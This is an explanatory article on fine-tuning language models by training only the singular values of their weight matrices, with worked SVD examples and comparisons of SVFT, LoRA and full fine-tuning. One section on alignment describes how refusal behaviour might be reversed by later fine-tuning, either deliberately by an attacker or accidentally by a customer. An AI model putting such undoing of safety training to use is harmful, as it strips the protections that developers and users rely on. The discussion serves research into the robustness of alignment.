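# Fine-tuning only the singular values of a language model's weights

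## Singular values and the claim that post-training rescales existing directions

Singular-value-only tuning is a family of methods for adapting a language model after its main training. A language model consists mostly of large tables of numbers called weight matrices. Singular value decomposition writes each matrix as a sum of directions, each multiplied by a strength called a singular value. These methods freeze the directions and train only the strengths, so they train far fewer numbers than full fine-tuning does. They also bear on whether the later stages of training give a model something new or mostly adjust the strength of what the first stage built.

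### Weight matrices and the stages of training

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or parts of words), represents each token as a vector (a list of numbers, often several thousand long), and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between positions in the text, and a feed-forward part, which processes each position separately. Both parts work largely by matrix multiplication, in which a weight matrix W turns an input vector x into an output vector y = Wx. *The Truth is in There* (Sharma, Ash and Misra, 2023) lists six such matrices per layer, four in attention (query, key, value and output) and two in the feed-forward part. Many newer models have a third feed-forward matrix.

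Pretraining sets the weights in these matrices by adjusting them to reduce the model's error in predicting the next token across a very large text collection (Türkoğlu, *Large Language Models*, 2026). The result is a base model. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to the later stages of training, a base model given a question tends to continue the text instead of answering.

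Post-training is all the training that follows base-model training. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to predict the tokens of example answers. Preference training uses pairs of answers and a judgement of which one is better. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model generates its own answers, each answer receives a reward, and training makes highly rewarded answers more likely. For mathematics and code, the reward can come from a program that checks the result. Olmo 3, a family of fully open models from the Allen Institute for AI, went through all of these stages. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining and, for the larger model, about 47 days of base-model training and about 9 days of post-training.

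The simplest way to carry out any of these later stages is full fine-tuning, which can change every weight. It turns a pretrained matrix W₀ into W₀ + ΔW, where ΔW can be any matrix of the same size. Storing a separate full copy of a large model for every task takes a lot of storage. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) proposed an alternative, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which most later work uses as its baseline. LoRA freezes W₀ and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is the change, so W = W₀ + BA. If W₀ is d × k, then B is d × r and A is r × k, with the rank r far smaller than d or k. On GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, this cut the size of a stored task version from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes, and LoRA matched or beat full fine-tuning on the three tasks tested.

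### The singular value decomposition

The singular value decomposition (SVD) writes a matrix as W = UΣVᵀ. The columns of V are the input directions v₁, v₂ and so on, and the columns of U are the output directions u₁, u₂ and so on. Within each set, every vector has length one and stands at right angles to the others. Σ is zero except on its diagonal, where the singular values σ₁, σ₂, … stand in descending order, none of them negative. Multiplied out, this is a sum:

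W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each term multiplies the component of x along vᵢ by σᵢ and adds the result to the output in the direction uᵢ.

For example, the 2 × 2 matrix W with rows (6, 8) and (4, −3) has input directions v₁ = (0.6, 0.8) and v₂ = (0.8, −0.6), output directions u₁ = (1, 0) and u₂ = (0, 1), and singular values 10 and 5. It turns v₁ into (10, 0) and v₂ into (0, 5). The part of the input x = (1, 1) along v₁ is 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4, and the part along v₂ is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. The first channel contributes 10 × 1.4 = 14 along u₁ and the second contributes 5 × 0.2 = 1 along u₂, so the output is (14, 1), the same as multiplying W by x directly.

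Raising σ₂ from 5 to 10 would double the second channel's contribution for every input, but it would not send any of v₁ to u₂. To do that, the matrix needs a term of the form m·u₂v₁ᵀ, which connects an input direction to a different output direction. The number m is called an off-diagonal coefficient because, in the grid of all possible pairings, it lies off the diagonal that the singular values occupy. Adding such terms generally rotates the singular vectors, so the old u's and v's are no longer the singular vectors of the new matrix.

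Singular-value-only tuning trains a matrix's singular values and leaves its singular vectors fixed, so it cannot introduce new directions. Plain SVFT, the simplest variant in Lingam, Tejaswi and colleagues (2024), *SVFT*, works this way, and so does the method inside Transformer², a system from the Japanese company Sakana AI. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, which has about 16.8 million entries, singular-value-only tuning trains 4,096 numbers, while LoRA at rank 16 trains 131,072. LoRA can introduce any directions, but only a few, whereas singular-value-only tuning can adjust every channel in the matrix.

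### The rescaling hypothesis

The rescaling hypothesis is that post-training mostly changes the strengths of directions built in pretraining, not the directions themselves. Sun, Cetin and Tang (2025) give the intuition behind it in *Transformer-Squared*. They argue that pretrained weights already contain the abilities many tasks need, so efficient fine-tuning should make those abilities easier to express and need not add new features.

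As evidence, they cite Sharma and colleagues, who took GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters, and set the smaller singular values of a chosen weight matrix to zero. Without any training, accuracy on CounterFact, a test of factual recall, rose from 13.3% to 24.1%. On the questions that the edit fixed, the original model had mostly answered with very common words such as "the" or "of". The model seems to have contained the right answer, but the components with small singular values masked it. The result is narrow, because it concerns recall of single facts and the gain came from searching the layers for the most helpful edit. The same edit in early layers tended to do harm.

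Hu and colleagues had earlier found similar evidence in GPT-3. They took the directions of a trained rank-4 LoRA update to one attention matrix and measured how much of the original matrix lay along them. The result was 0.32, compared with 0.02 for random directions and 21.67 for the matrix's own strongest directions. The update had size 6.91, more than twenty times the 0.32 already present along its directions. They concluded that LoRA may amplify features that pretraining learned but did not emphasise. This is close to the rescaling hypothesis but not the same, because the directions come from the update and need not match the input-output pairs of the original matrix.

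Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) give the fullest statement of this claim in *Pretraining Induces a Reusable Spectral Basis for Downstream Task Adaptation*. They found that the leading singular vectors of pretrained matrices stay largely stable under fine-tuning, and inferred that adaptation happens mainly by reweighting the dominant components. To test this, they froze all singular vectors and trained only coefficients among the strongest ones. With 0.2% of the parameters, this was competitive on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks. But "reweighting" is used loosely in much of this literature. Here it includes new connections between old directions as well as new strengths, because the trained coefficients form a full square block, including off-diagonal entries.

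The intuition that a model already had an ability can be right even if the hypothesis that post-training rescales existing directions is wrong. The intuition is about what pretraining taught the model. Its best-known form is the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns what it knows in pretraining and that post-training mainly teaches it a format and style of response. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) gives a clear example. Simple classifiers reading the internal states of several models could tell true statements from false ones almost perfectly, even when the statements contained a negation. Several base models nevertheless answered badly when asked, and post-training corrected their answers. Such a correction may well mean connecting an existing input direction to a different output direction, which is an off-diagonal change, not a rescaling.

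Not every behaviour fits the idea that post-training brings out a dormant ability. *KV-Cache Patching* (2026) transplanted internal states from fine-tuned models into their base models. For the conventions and dispositions it studied, the states that the fine-tuned model computed from the prompt were enough to produce the new behaviour in an unmodified base model. The capabilities it studied mostly needed the fine-tuned weights while the model wrote its answer. Whether post-training rescales existing directions therefore probably depends on what it is meant to teach.

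### Two questions that need separate answers

The rescaling hypothesis could look true for two reasons. Training only the singular values might be enough to reach the behaviour that unrestricted training reaches, or unrestricted training might itself change mainly the singular values. Experiments with frozen directions can test only the first possibility, since testing the second requires measurements on models trained without that restriction.

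The 2 × 2 matrix shows how the answers can differ. Suppose training has a single example, in which the input (1, 1) should give the output (14, 3) instead of (14, 1). Tuning only the singular values can achieve this by raising σ₂ from 5 to 15, since the second channel receives 0.2 of the input. Gradient descent on all four entries, starting from the same matrix and minimising the squared error, instead adds 1 to each entry of the second row.

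| | Rows of the matrix | Output for (1, 1) | Output for (1, 0) | Size of the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | (6, 8), (4, −3) | (14, 1) | (6, 4) | – |
| Only singular values trained | (6, 8), (12, −9) | (14, 3) | (6, 12) | 10 |
| Every weight trained | (6, 8), (5, −2) | (14, 3) | (6, 5) | 1.41 |

(The size is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in the entries.)

Both runs fit the example perfectly, so changing only the singular values is sufficient here. But rescaling existing directions does not describe what the unrestricted run did. In terms of the old directions, its change has a coefficient of 1.4 on u₂v₁ᵀ and 0.2 on u₂v₂ᵀ, which puts 98% of the squared size off the diagonal. The new singular values are about 10.13 and 5.13, barely different from before, while the leading input direction has turned by about 5 degrees and the leading output direction by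 about 11. Most of the input lay along v₁, so the smallest correction runs through v₁. The restricted run could not make that correction and had to triple a singular value instead.

The last two columns show why comparing methods by their scores can be misleading, because two models can agree on every training example and still differ on a new input.

Another check is to delete the diagonal part of an unrestricted change and see how much of the change's effect remains. In the example, this lowers the second output from 3 to 2.96. In *GRRR*, Qi, Tang and Zhu (2026) made the corresponding deletion in real post-trained models and found that most of the gains in mathematics usually remained. This check is useful because size alone can also mislead in the other direction. A change might be nearly all rescaling by size while the behaviour depends on the small remainder.

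The evidence for sufficiency is mostly benchmark scores. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021) introduced GSM8K, which contains 8,500 grade-school word problems that take two to eight steps of basic arithmetic. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (2021) introduced MATH, which contains 12,500 high-school competition problems, scored by exact match of the final answer. *LLM-Adapters* (2023) describes the commonsense suite, which combines eight sets of yes/no or multiple-choice questions on everyday physical and social situations, sentence completion and school science. These benchmarks are no longer hard for strong models, and Ettinger and colleagues report 96.2% on MATH for their best 32-billion-parameter model. But the benchmarks still show differences between fine-tuning methods on the smaller and older models that most of this research uses.

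### Why the answer matters for alignment

Developers use post-training for much of alignment, which means shaping a model's behaviour to match stated human goals and constraints. If a model learned to refuse dangerous requests only by rescaling existing directions, every direction behind its earlier compliance would still be in the weights at a different strength, unless training had reduced that strength to zero. Raising the right strengths again could bring the compliance back. An attacker might do this on purpose, or a customer might do it by accident while fine-tuning for something harmless.

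Observed behaviour gives this worry some support. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that later fine-tuning reverses earlier alignment in several settings, and that repeating the earlier training realigns the model faster than the first time. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) found that later benign SFT can erase a trained behaviour while leaving the model's capabilities intact. *TuCo* (2025) cites earlier work on synthetic tasks in which fine-tuning formed a thin "wrapper" around pretrained capabilities, and a little more fine-tuning removed it. In contrast, *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) continued to train its post-trained models on harmless material for a substantial number of tokens, and their alignment did not return to its level at the end of pretraining.

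Alignment can be fragile without rescaling being the cause, because a small off-diagonal change is also easy to undo. In the worked example, the unrestricted change was about a seventh of the size of the rescaling, so it left the matrix much closer to where it started. The rescaling hypothesis also predicts that restoring the pretrained singular values alone should bring back the old behaviour.

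## What a singular-value-only update can and cannot change

Singular-value-only tuning replaces W = UΣVᵀ with W′ = U(Σ + M)Vᵀ, where M is diagonal with entries mᵢ. This changes the strength of channel i from σᵢ to σᵢ + mᵢ. Plain SVFT trains the mᵢ directly. SVF, the method used in Transformer², instead trains a multiplier zᵢ for each channel, which makes the new strength zᵢσᵢ. Since mᵢ = (zᵢ − 1)σᵢ, the two forms can produce the same matrices, except that a multiplier cannot change a strength that is exactly zero. However, the two forms update the weights differently during training.

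### The gradients of the two forms

Let L be the loss (the error that training reduces) and G the matrix of its derivatives with respect to the entries of W. Raising mᵢ by a small amount ε adds ε·uᵢvᵢᵀ to the weight matrix. By the chain rule, the effect on the loss is the sum of the entries of that change, each multiplied by the matching entry of G. This gives

∂L/∂mᵢ = uᵢᵀGvᵢ

For a single input x, the weight gradient G equals gxᵀ, where g is the derivative of the loss with respect to the layer's output. The gradient for the singular value σᵢ is then (uᵢ·g)(vᵢ·x), so σᵢ changes only if x has a component along vᵢ and the loss depends on the output along uᵢ. Singular-value-only tuning uses only these products, while full fine-tuning can also use (uᵢ·g)(vⱼ·x) with i ≠ j, which pairs the input direction of one singular value with the output direction of another.

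Raising a multiplier zᵢ by ε adds εσᵢ·uᵢvᵢᵀ, so its gradient has an extra factor:

∂L/∂zᵢ = σᵢuᵢᵀGvᵢ

The factor σᵢ enters the change in strength twice, so small directions move more slowly. Under plain gradient descent with step size η, zᵢ changes by −ησᵢuᵢᵀGvᵢ. The strength is σᵢzᵢ, so it changes by −ησᵢ²uᵢᵀGvᵢ. If two directions have the same uᵢᵀGvᵢ, one with strength 0.1 moves 1/10,000 as far as one with strength 10, whereas in the additive form they would move equally far.

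Both methods use AdamW, an optimiser that divides each gradient by a running estimate of its size. This roughly cancels one of the two factors, so each trained number moves by about the learning rate per step. Lingam and colleagues train plain SVFT at a learning rate of 0.05, so a step at the full rate can change any strength by about 0.05, however small that strength is. Sun and colleagues train SVF at 0.002, which for a plain multiplier changes a strength by about 0.2% of its current value per step. A direction of strength 0.1 could lose half its strength in one step of SVFT but would need hundreds of steps of SVF.

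The figure for SVF is only a rough guide. Sun and colleagues list a starting mean of 0.1 for z, which would shrink every matrix to a tenth of its size if z were the multiplier. The released code, as quoted in the blog post *I read the paper and code do you dont have to* (2025), first passes the learned numbers through a function and then multiplies the rebuilt matrix by a normalisation factor. Both steps affect how fast the singular values change, but they leave the directions unchanged.

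How an update treats directions with small singular values matters because there are so many of them. In Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, Sun and colleagues found that the 256 largest singular values of a matrix make up less than half of the sum of all its singular values on average, and less than 20% in the feed-forward matrices. They call this share variance, but variance is calculated from the squared singular values, which would give the leading directions a larger share.

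### Structure, expressivity and rank

Lingam and colleagues prove a lemma with three parts.

If M is diagonal, then Σ + M is also diagonal, so U(Σ + M)Vᵀ is a singular value decomposition of the new matrix, apart from the signs and order of the diagonal entries. A diagonal M therefore does not rotate the singular vectors, though off-diagonal entries generally would.

A singular value cannot be negative, but σᵢ + mᵢ can. If training changes a strength from 2 to −1, the standard decomposition of the new matrix has a singular value of 1 and a reversed vᵢ. The reversed vᵢ still lies along the same line, but the effect on the model is large, because an input that used to push the output towards uᵢ now pushes it away. "Rescaling" here includes switching a channel off and inverting it.

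A decomposition lists singular values from largest to smallest, so if one strength overtakes another during training, their channels trade places in the list. Comparing the singular vectors at the same position before and after training would then show a turn of 90 degrees, although neither direction had moved. The proof's claim that the new decomposition is unique up to signs holds only if no two of the new strengths have the same size. If two do, other pairs of directions in the same plane work equally well.

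The second part concerns expressivity. If every entry of M is trainable, the update can turn W into any target matrix P. Setting M = Uᵀ(P − W)V gives W + UMVᵀ = P, because UUᵀ and VVᵀ are identity matrices. Plain SVFT trains only the diagonal of M, so it can reach P only if Uᵀ(P − W)V is diagonal.

The same formula can measure any change. Multiplying by U and V preserves lengths, so the squared entries of M add up to the squared size of the change. The best approximation by rescaling the singular values keeps the diagonal of M, and its squared error is the sum of the squared off-diagonal entries.

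The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions in which it can produce output. Each non-zero entry of M contributes a multiple of uᵢvⱼᵀ, which has rank one, so k non-zero entries give a change whose rank is at most k and at most the smaller dimension of the matrix. If M is diagonal, the rank is exactly k. Training all the singular values can therefore produce a change of full rank, whereas the rank of LoRA's change is at most the chosen value r.

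### A change that rescaling reaches and one that it cannot approach

The 2 × 2 matrix from the previous section, with rows (6, 8) and (4, −3), has strengths 10 and 5. Singular-value-only tuning can turn it into any matrix whose first row is a multiple of (0.6, 0.8) and whose second row is a multiple of (0.8, −0.6).

The matrix with rows (3, 4) and (8, −6) fits this pattern, because setting m₁ = −5 and m₂ = 5 produces it exactly. The strengths become 5 and 10, so the old second channel is now the leading one. All four entries change, and the size of the change is 7.07.

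The target with rows (6, 8) and (4.6, −2.2) differs from the original by exactly u₂v₁ᵀ, a single off-diagonal coefficient of 1. This change is about a seventh of the size of the previous one, but rescaling cannot bring the matrix any closer to the target. For any m₁ and m₂, the squared distance to the target is m₁² + m₂² + 1, which is smallest when both are zero. Training on this distance would leave the singular values unchanged, because G is proportional to u₂v₁ᵀ and so u₁ᵀGv₁ and u₂ᵀGv₂ are both zero.

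A real loss depends on outputs for particular inputs, not on the distance between matrices, so rescaling can sometimes reduce the error even though it cannot reproduce the missing term. The missing term adds v₁·x to the output along u₂, where rescaling can add only a multiple of v₂·x. If these two quantities have correlation ρ over the training inputs (computed without subtracting their means), the best rescaling removes a fraction ρ² of the squared error, which is a quarter when ρ is 0.5 and nothing when ρ is 0. With only one training example, ρ is 1 or −1 as long as neither quantity is zero, which is why tuning the singular values could fit the single example in the previous section perfectly. Success on narrow training data may therefore reflect correlations among the inputs more than the kind of change the task needs.

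### Full rank in a very small part of the space

For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, the numbers are as follows.

| What training changes | Trained numbers | Compared with all entries | Highest rank of the change | Share of a random change it can match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every entry | 16,777,216 | 100% | 4,096 | 100% |
| Singular values only | 4,096 | 0.024% | 4,096 | 0.024% |
| LoRA, rank 1 | 8,192 | 0.049% | 1 | about 0.1% |
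| LoRA, rank 16 | 131,072 | 0.78% | 16 | about 1.5% |

The last column gives shares of squared size for a change whose entries are independent random numbers of the same typical size. Such a change has 4,096² coefficients when written in terms of the original singular directions, each with the same expected square. Only 4,096 of them lie on the diagonal, which therefore holds 1/4,096 of the total on average. LoRA does a little better for its rank because its directions can be fitted to the change.

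A common argument for these methods is that their updates have high rank. *VectorFit* (Hegde, Kaur and Tiwari, 2025) trains singular values together with the bias terms that a layer adds to its output, and stresses that the resulting update has a rank comparable to that of full fine-tuning. Sun and colleagues concede that scaling alone may seem limited, but argue that a full-rank change technically provides more information than a low-rank one. However, rank is a poor measure of how freely a method can change a matrix. Multiplying a whole matrix by 1.1 is usually a full-rank change, yet it has only one adjustable number. The table shows that a method can adjust every channel and still be incapable of almost all possible changes.

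Real updates are not random, so 1/4,096 is best used as a baseline. If 1% of a real update's squared size lay on the diagonal, that would be about 41 times the share expected by chance, which would suggest that training favours rescaling. The other 99% would still come from changes other than rescaling.

A very small part of the space may still be enough for a narrow task. Suppose a task's inputs vary in only 64 dimensions and only 64 dimensions of the layer's output matter. The task then depends on a 64 × 64 block of the change, which has 4,096 entries. Each entry gives one equation, and a matrix with 4,096 singular values has 4,096 unknowns, so a solution almost always exists if these dimensions have no special relation to the singular vectors. However, the required changes to the singular values may be enormous, and they also alter the layer's output for every other input.

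### What many rescaled layers can do together

A model has many matrices, and rescaling several of them can do things that rescaling one cannot. If one matrix feeds directly into another, their product is

W₂′W₁′ = U₂S₂(V₂ᵀU₁)S₁V₁ᵀ

where S₁ and S₂ hold the new strengths. The matrix V₂ᵀU₁ in the middle is fixed, and it mixes the output directions of the first matrix into the input directions of the second. Because of this mixing, changing only S₁ and S₂ can turn the singular vectors of the product.

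For example, let W₁ have rows (2, 0) and (0, 1), and let W₂ have rows (2, 1) and (1, 2). The singular vectors of W₂ lie at 45 degrees to those of W₁, and its singular values are 3 and 1. The product W₂W₁ has rows (4, 1) and (2, 2). Raising the smaller singular value of W₂ from 1 to 2 changes the product's rows to (5, 0.5) and (1, 2.5). This turns the product's leading input direction by about 10 degrees, although the singular vectors of W₁ and W₂ are unchanged. Something similar can happen in attention, where the model compares positions by multiplying the outputs of the query and key matrices.

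With enough layers, this freedom extends to every linear map. *ACDC* (Moczulski, Denil and colleagues, 2015) studies layers that multiply a signal by an adjustable diagonal matrix, apply a Fourier transform, multiply by a second adjustable diagonal matrix and transform back. The second half of such a layer has fixed directions and trainable strengths, much like a layer under singular-value-only tuning. One layer has 2N adjustable numbers and cannot express every N × N matrix, but a stack of N layers can approximate any such matrix arbitrarily closely. The proof uses a factorisation theorem by Huhtanen and Perämäki. *Understanding and Training Deep Diagonal Circulant Neural Networks* (2019) states a version with 2N − 1 alternating factors.

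These results use complex numbers and far more layers than a language model has. At a width of 4,096, the theorem requires 4,096 layers, while Llama-3-8B has 32. The model also has too few singular values to produce an arbitrary linear map of that size. Plain SVFT, the method from Lingam and colleagues, trains about 483,000 numbers in Llama-3-8B, while a single 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has 16.8 million entries.

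Language models also have nonlinear steps between their matrices, and the closest theorems for nonlinear networks concern a different kind of scaling. In *Training BatchNorm and Only BatchNorm*, Frankle, Schwab and Morcos (2020) froze image networks at their random starting weights and trained only the numbers that rescale and shift each feature. Accuracy was surprisingly high, partly because training had switched off about a third of the random features.

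Giannou, Rajput and Papailiopoulos (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Tuning Only the Normalization Layers*, proved that a frozen random network can reproduce another network exactly when only its scales and shifts are tuned. The target network has width d and uses ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. The random network has twice as many layers, with widths that alternate between d² and d. With probability 1, some choice of scales and shifts makes the two networks agree on every input of length at most one.

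The argument is similar to the count for the narrow task above. Two random layers with d² units between them give a sum of d² random rank-one matrices, each multiplied by a trainable scale. These matrices almost surely span the space of d × d matrices, so the right scales can build any target. Large enough shifts can keep the intermediate units positive, so that ReLU has no effect.

Rebuilding a d × d layer takes about d² scales, as many as the layer has weights, so the theorem gives no saving in trained parameters. A pretrained d × d matrix has only d singular values, and its singular vectors are learned rather than random. Giannou and colleagues prove that suitable scales exist but do not study whether training would find them.

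A newer theorem, from *Sharp Approximation Rates for Neural Networks with Affine Latent Parameterizations* (Zhang, 2026), applies more directly to singular-value-only tuning because it covers any method in which the weights are a fixed starting point plus a linear function of the trained numbers. It considers how well a network with at most P weights and biases, all controlled by M trained numbers, can approximate any function of d inputs that does not change too abruptly, with smoothness measured by an exponent α between 0 and 1. With the best possible design, the worst-case error shrinks in proportion to (P·min{M, P})^(−α/d). Even a small, fixed number of trained numbers can therefore reach any accuracy with such a design if the frozen network is large enough.

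The theorem gives only limited support for rescaling a pretrained model, because its network and fixed linear function are chosen to make rescaling work, while singular-value-only tuning has to use the directions that pretraining produced. The construction also needs exact real arithmetic, since a single trained number may encode a long string of binary digits, and a tiny change in the target function can require a very different code. Ordinary training is very unlikely to find such a solution. The lower bound carries over better, because no choice of frozen singular vectors in the fully connected ReLU networks that Zhang studies can beat this rate across the whole class of functions.

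### Costs in time and memory

Before training starts, the method must decompose every matrix it will adapt. For a square matrix, the computation grows roughly with the cube of the width, but it happens only once. Hegde and colleagues report that it took a few extra seconds for the models they tested, the largest of which were far smaller than current language models.

Training then needs U and V in memory. For a square matrix, they take twice as much space as W. For a matrix of 4,096 by 14,336, the shape of the feed-forward matrices in Llama-3-8B, they take about 29% more space than W if only the singular vectors paired with a singular value are kept. Multiplying an input by the separate factors also takes more arithmetic than multiplying it by W.

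Total training memory increases by less than this, because it also holds intermediate results and other data that do not double. Lingam and colleagues put SVFT's memory use at roughly double that of LoRA in their first preprint, then measured it for the final version and revised the figure to about 1.2 times. Plain SVFT peaked at 21.9 gigabytes on Gemma-2B, compared with 19.1 for rank-32 LoRA, and at 74.0 gigabytes on Llama-3-8B, compared with 58.4. These comparisons are somewhat unfavourable to SVFT, which adapted seven types of matrix while LoRA adapted five. When both adapted the same five types in Gemma-2B, an SVFT variant with off-diagonal coefficients used about 9% more memory than rank-4 LoRA.

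Hegde and colleagues avoid some of the overhead by replacing W with its factors and training the singular values in place, without a separate matrix M. On DeBERTaV3-base, a small language model, this gave 18% more parameters in total than rank-1 LoRA, but similar memory use during training. (They call the list of singular values the "singular vector", which is not the usual meaning of the term.)

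Dropping the directions with the smallest singular values would save memory. Lingam and colleagues tried this on Gemma-2B, keeping 1,536 of 2,048 directions, and accuracy on GSM8K fell from 40.3% to 16.4%. They take this as evidence that all the singular vectors matter for fine-tuning. But the cut also removed the small components from the pretrained matrix itself, so much of the loss may come from damage to the model rather than from training fewer singular values.

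After training, multiplying the three factors together gives an ordinary matrix of the original size, so the adapted model runs as fast as the original and needs no more memory. Storing a version for a particular task requires only the new singular values, as long as the user keeps the pretrained model and can recover the same singular vectors. For Gemma-2B, plain SVFT trains about 194,000 singular values, which take up about 0.4 megabytes at two bytes each.

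## Supervised training of singular values: SVFT and its relatives

A version of Gemma-2B that fits into 0.4 megabytes is useful only if it performs about as well as one trained without the restriction. The main supervised evidence comes from Lingam and colleagues, who fine-tuned Gemma-2B, Gemma-7B and Llama-3-8B with SVFT and several other methods. They tested SVFT with the diagonal alone and with some off-diagonal coefficients added, so their results also show how much performance changes when training can connect existing directions in new ways.

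### Four patterns of trainable coefficients

In SVFT, a pattern chosen before training determines which entries of M, the matrix of trainable coefficients, can move away from zero.

The plain pattern trains only the diagonal. The banded pattern also trains the d entries on either side of the diagonal, so an input direction can connect to output directions whose singular values rank within d places of its own. The random pattern trains randomly chosen entries. The top-k pattern trains the k entries for which the overlap uᵢᵀvⱼ between the output and input directions is largest. This works only if inputs and outputs have the same length. It is also not obvious why the overlap should matter, since a layer does not normally feed its output back into itself.

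Even the wider patterns leave most of M at zero. In a matrix with 2,048 rows and columns, a band with d = 16 has 67,312 trainable entries out of about 4.2 million, or 1.6%, compared with 2,048 for the plain pattern.

For mathematics, Lingam and colleagues trained for two passes on MetaMathQA-40K, which contains 40,000 examples from a collection of GSM8K and MATH training questions rewritten by a language model. The training data therefore closely resemble the tests. For the commonsense suite, they trained for three passes on 15,000 examples from the training sets of all eight tasks. They ran each configuration only once because they lacked the computing power for more.

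### Scores with the diagonal alone

The table gives accuracy in per cent. The last column shows the random pattern for mathematics and the banded pattern for commonsense.

| Test and model | Plain SVFT | LoRA, rank 32 | Full fine-tuning | SVFT with off-diagonal coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Gemma-2B | 40.34 | 43.06 | 52.69 | 50.03 |
| GSM8K, Gemma-7B | 73.50 | 76.57 | 74.67 | 76.81 |
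| GSM8K, Llama-3-8B | 69.22 | 75.89 | 64.13 | 75.90 |
| MATH, Gemma-2B | 14.38 | 15.50 | 17.94 | 15.56 |
| MATH, Gemma-7B | 27.30 | 29.34 | 25.70 | 29.98 |
| MATH, Llama-3-8B | 20.44 | 24.74 | 16.24 | 24.22 |
| Commonsense, Gemma-2B | 55.81 | 62.43 | 67.45 | 65.86 |
| Commonsense, Gemma-7B | 80.85 | 83.69 | 84.19 | 83.35 |

Plain SVFT scores below rank-32 LoRA in every row. Some of the gaps are small enough to be doubtful on their own. The gap on Gemma-2B, for example, is 2.7 points, and a GSM8K score near 40% has a standard error of about 1.4 points because the test has 1,319 questions. But LoRA scores higher in all eight comparisons, and the gap on Llama-3-8B is 6.7 points.

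Plain SVFT does well for the number of parameters it trains. On the mathematics tests, rank-32 LoRA trained between 117 and 160 times as many. Even rank-1 LoRA, the smallest possible, trained more parameters than plain SVFT, and it scored lower on GSM8K with all three models (32.97, 72.40 and 68.84). Part of SVFT's lead on Gemma-2B comes from adapting seven types of matrix, while LoRA adapted five. When plain SVFT adapted the same five types, it scored 36.39, still ahead of rank-1 LoRA.

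Lingam and colleagues also tested the multiplier form that SVF uses. On GSM8K with Gemma-2B, both forms scored 36.39 with five types of matrix. With seven types, one scored 39.12 and the other 40.34. The two forms change small singular values at very different speeds, but this made little difference to the final scores.

The restriction hurts the smallest model most. With Gemma-2B, plain SVFT scored 12 points below full fine-tuning on both GSM8K and the commonsense suite. Two tasks account for more than half of the commonsense gap. On HellaSwag, where the model picks the most sensible of four endings to a scene, plain SVFT scored 32.47, compared with 25 for guessing. On WinoGrande, where the model picks which of two words fills a blank, it scored 47.04, slightly worse than guessing. Full fine-tuning reached 70.00 and 61.95 on these tasks, and the banded pattern reached 71.21 and 59.58. Gemma-2B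 therefore learned almost nothing about the two tasks through rescaling, though it could learn them well with off-diagonal coefficients. Gemma-7B did much better with plain SVFT, scoring 86.92 and 74.03, although its shortfalls on these tasks were still among its larger ones.

### What the 96% figure measures

The SVFT paper's abstract reports that the method recovers up to 96% of full fine-tuning performance while training 0.006% to 0.25% of the parameters. According to the introduction, the 96% figure is for Gemma-2B on GSM8K. SVFT's best score there is 50.03, with the random pattern, which is 95% of the full fine-tuning score of 52.69. That run trained 6.35 million coefficients (0.25% of the model), nearly all of them off the diagonal. Plain SVFT reaches 77% of the full fine-tuning score. The 0.006% figure is for plain SVFT on the larger models.

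Plain SVFT does reach 96% of full fine-tuning on the commonsense suite with Gemma-7B. But dividing one final score by another gives a method credit for everything the model could do before training. Suppose the untuned model scores b, the restricted method s and full fine-tuning f. The share of the gain that the restricted method recovers is then (s − b)/(f − b). The ratio s/f is larger than this by

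b(f − s) / (f(f − b))

which is positive whenever the untuned model scores above zero and the restricted method falls short of full fine-tuning. A method that changed nothing at all would still have a ratio of b/f.

Lingam and colleagues do not report untuned scores for the language tasks, so the share of the gain that SVFT recovers on GSM8K is unknown. If Gemma-2B scored 18% before training, for example, plain SVFT would have recovered 64% of the gain, although the ratio of final scores is 77%. The random pattern would have recovered 92%. For the commonsense suite, a rough floor is the score from guessing, about 35%. Measured from there, plain SVFT recovers 93% of the gain with Gemma-7B but only 64% with Gemma-2B, where the ratio of final scores is 83%.

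The image experiments do include a proper baseline, a run that trained only the final classifier and left the rest of the model unchanged. On RESISC45, a set of aerial photographs sorted by type of scene, this run scored 64.42 with the smaller of two vision transformers. Plain SVFT scored 70.55 and full fine-tuning scored 75.30. Plain SVFT therefore reached 94% of the full fine-tuning score, but the baseline already reached 86%. Measured from the baseline, plain SVFT achieved only 56% of the gain from full fine-tuning.

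### When full fine-tuning is a weak baseline

A restricted method can also look better than it is when the full fine-tuning run it is compared with did poorly. On Llama-3-8B, full fine-tuning scored 64.13 on GSM8K, almost 12 points below LoRA and 5 below plain SVFT. Measured by the ratio of final scores, plain SVFT recovered 108% of full fine-tuning's performance.

Full fine-tuning can reach any set of weights that LoRA or SVFT can reach, so its worse results must come from how the training went. Lingam and colleagues say that full fine-tuning overfits on the larger models, fitting the training examples at the expense of new questions. This is plausible with eight billion free weights and 40,000 examples. But overfitting depends heavily on the learning rate and the length of training, which they list for SVFT and not for full fine-tuning. The MATH scores also suggest a badly tuned run. After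 full fine-tuning, Llama-3-8B scored 16.24, below the 17.94 of Gemma-2B, a model less than a third of its size.

The differences between the paper's first preprint and its final version show how much a baseline can matter. In the preprint, Lingam and colleagues reported RESISC45 scores with the same vision transformer of 59.95 for training only the classifier, 67.19 for plain SVFT, and 68.03 for full fine-tuning. Plain SVFT therefore seemed to recover 90% of the gain from full fine-tuning. In the final version, the full fine-tuning score is seven points higher and the share is 56%. The language scores in the main tables did not change between the two versions, so nobody knows how a similar improvement in the full fine-tuning baseline would affect those comparisons.

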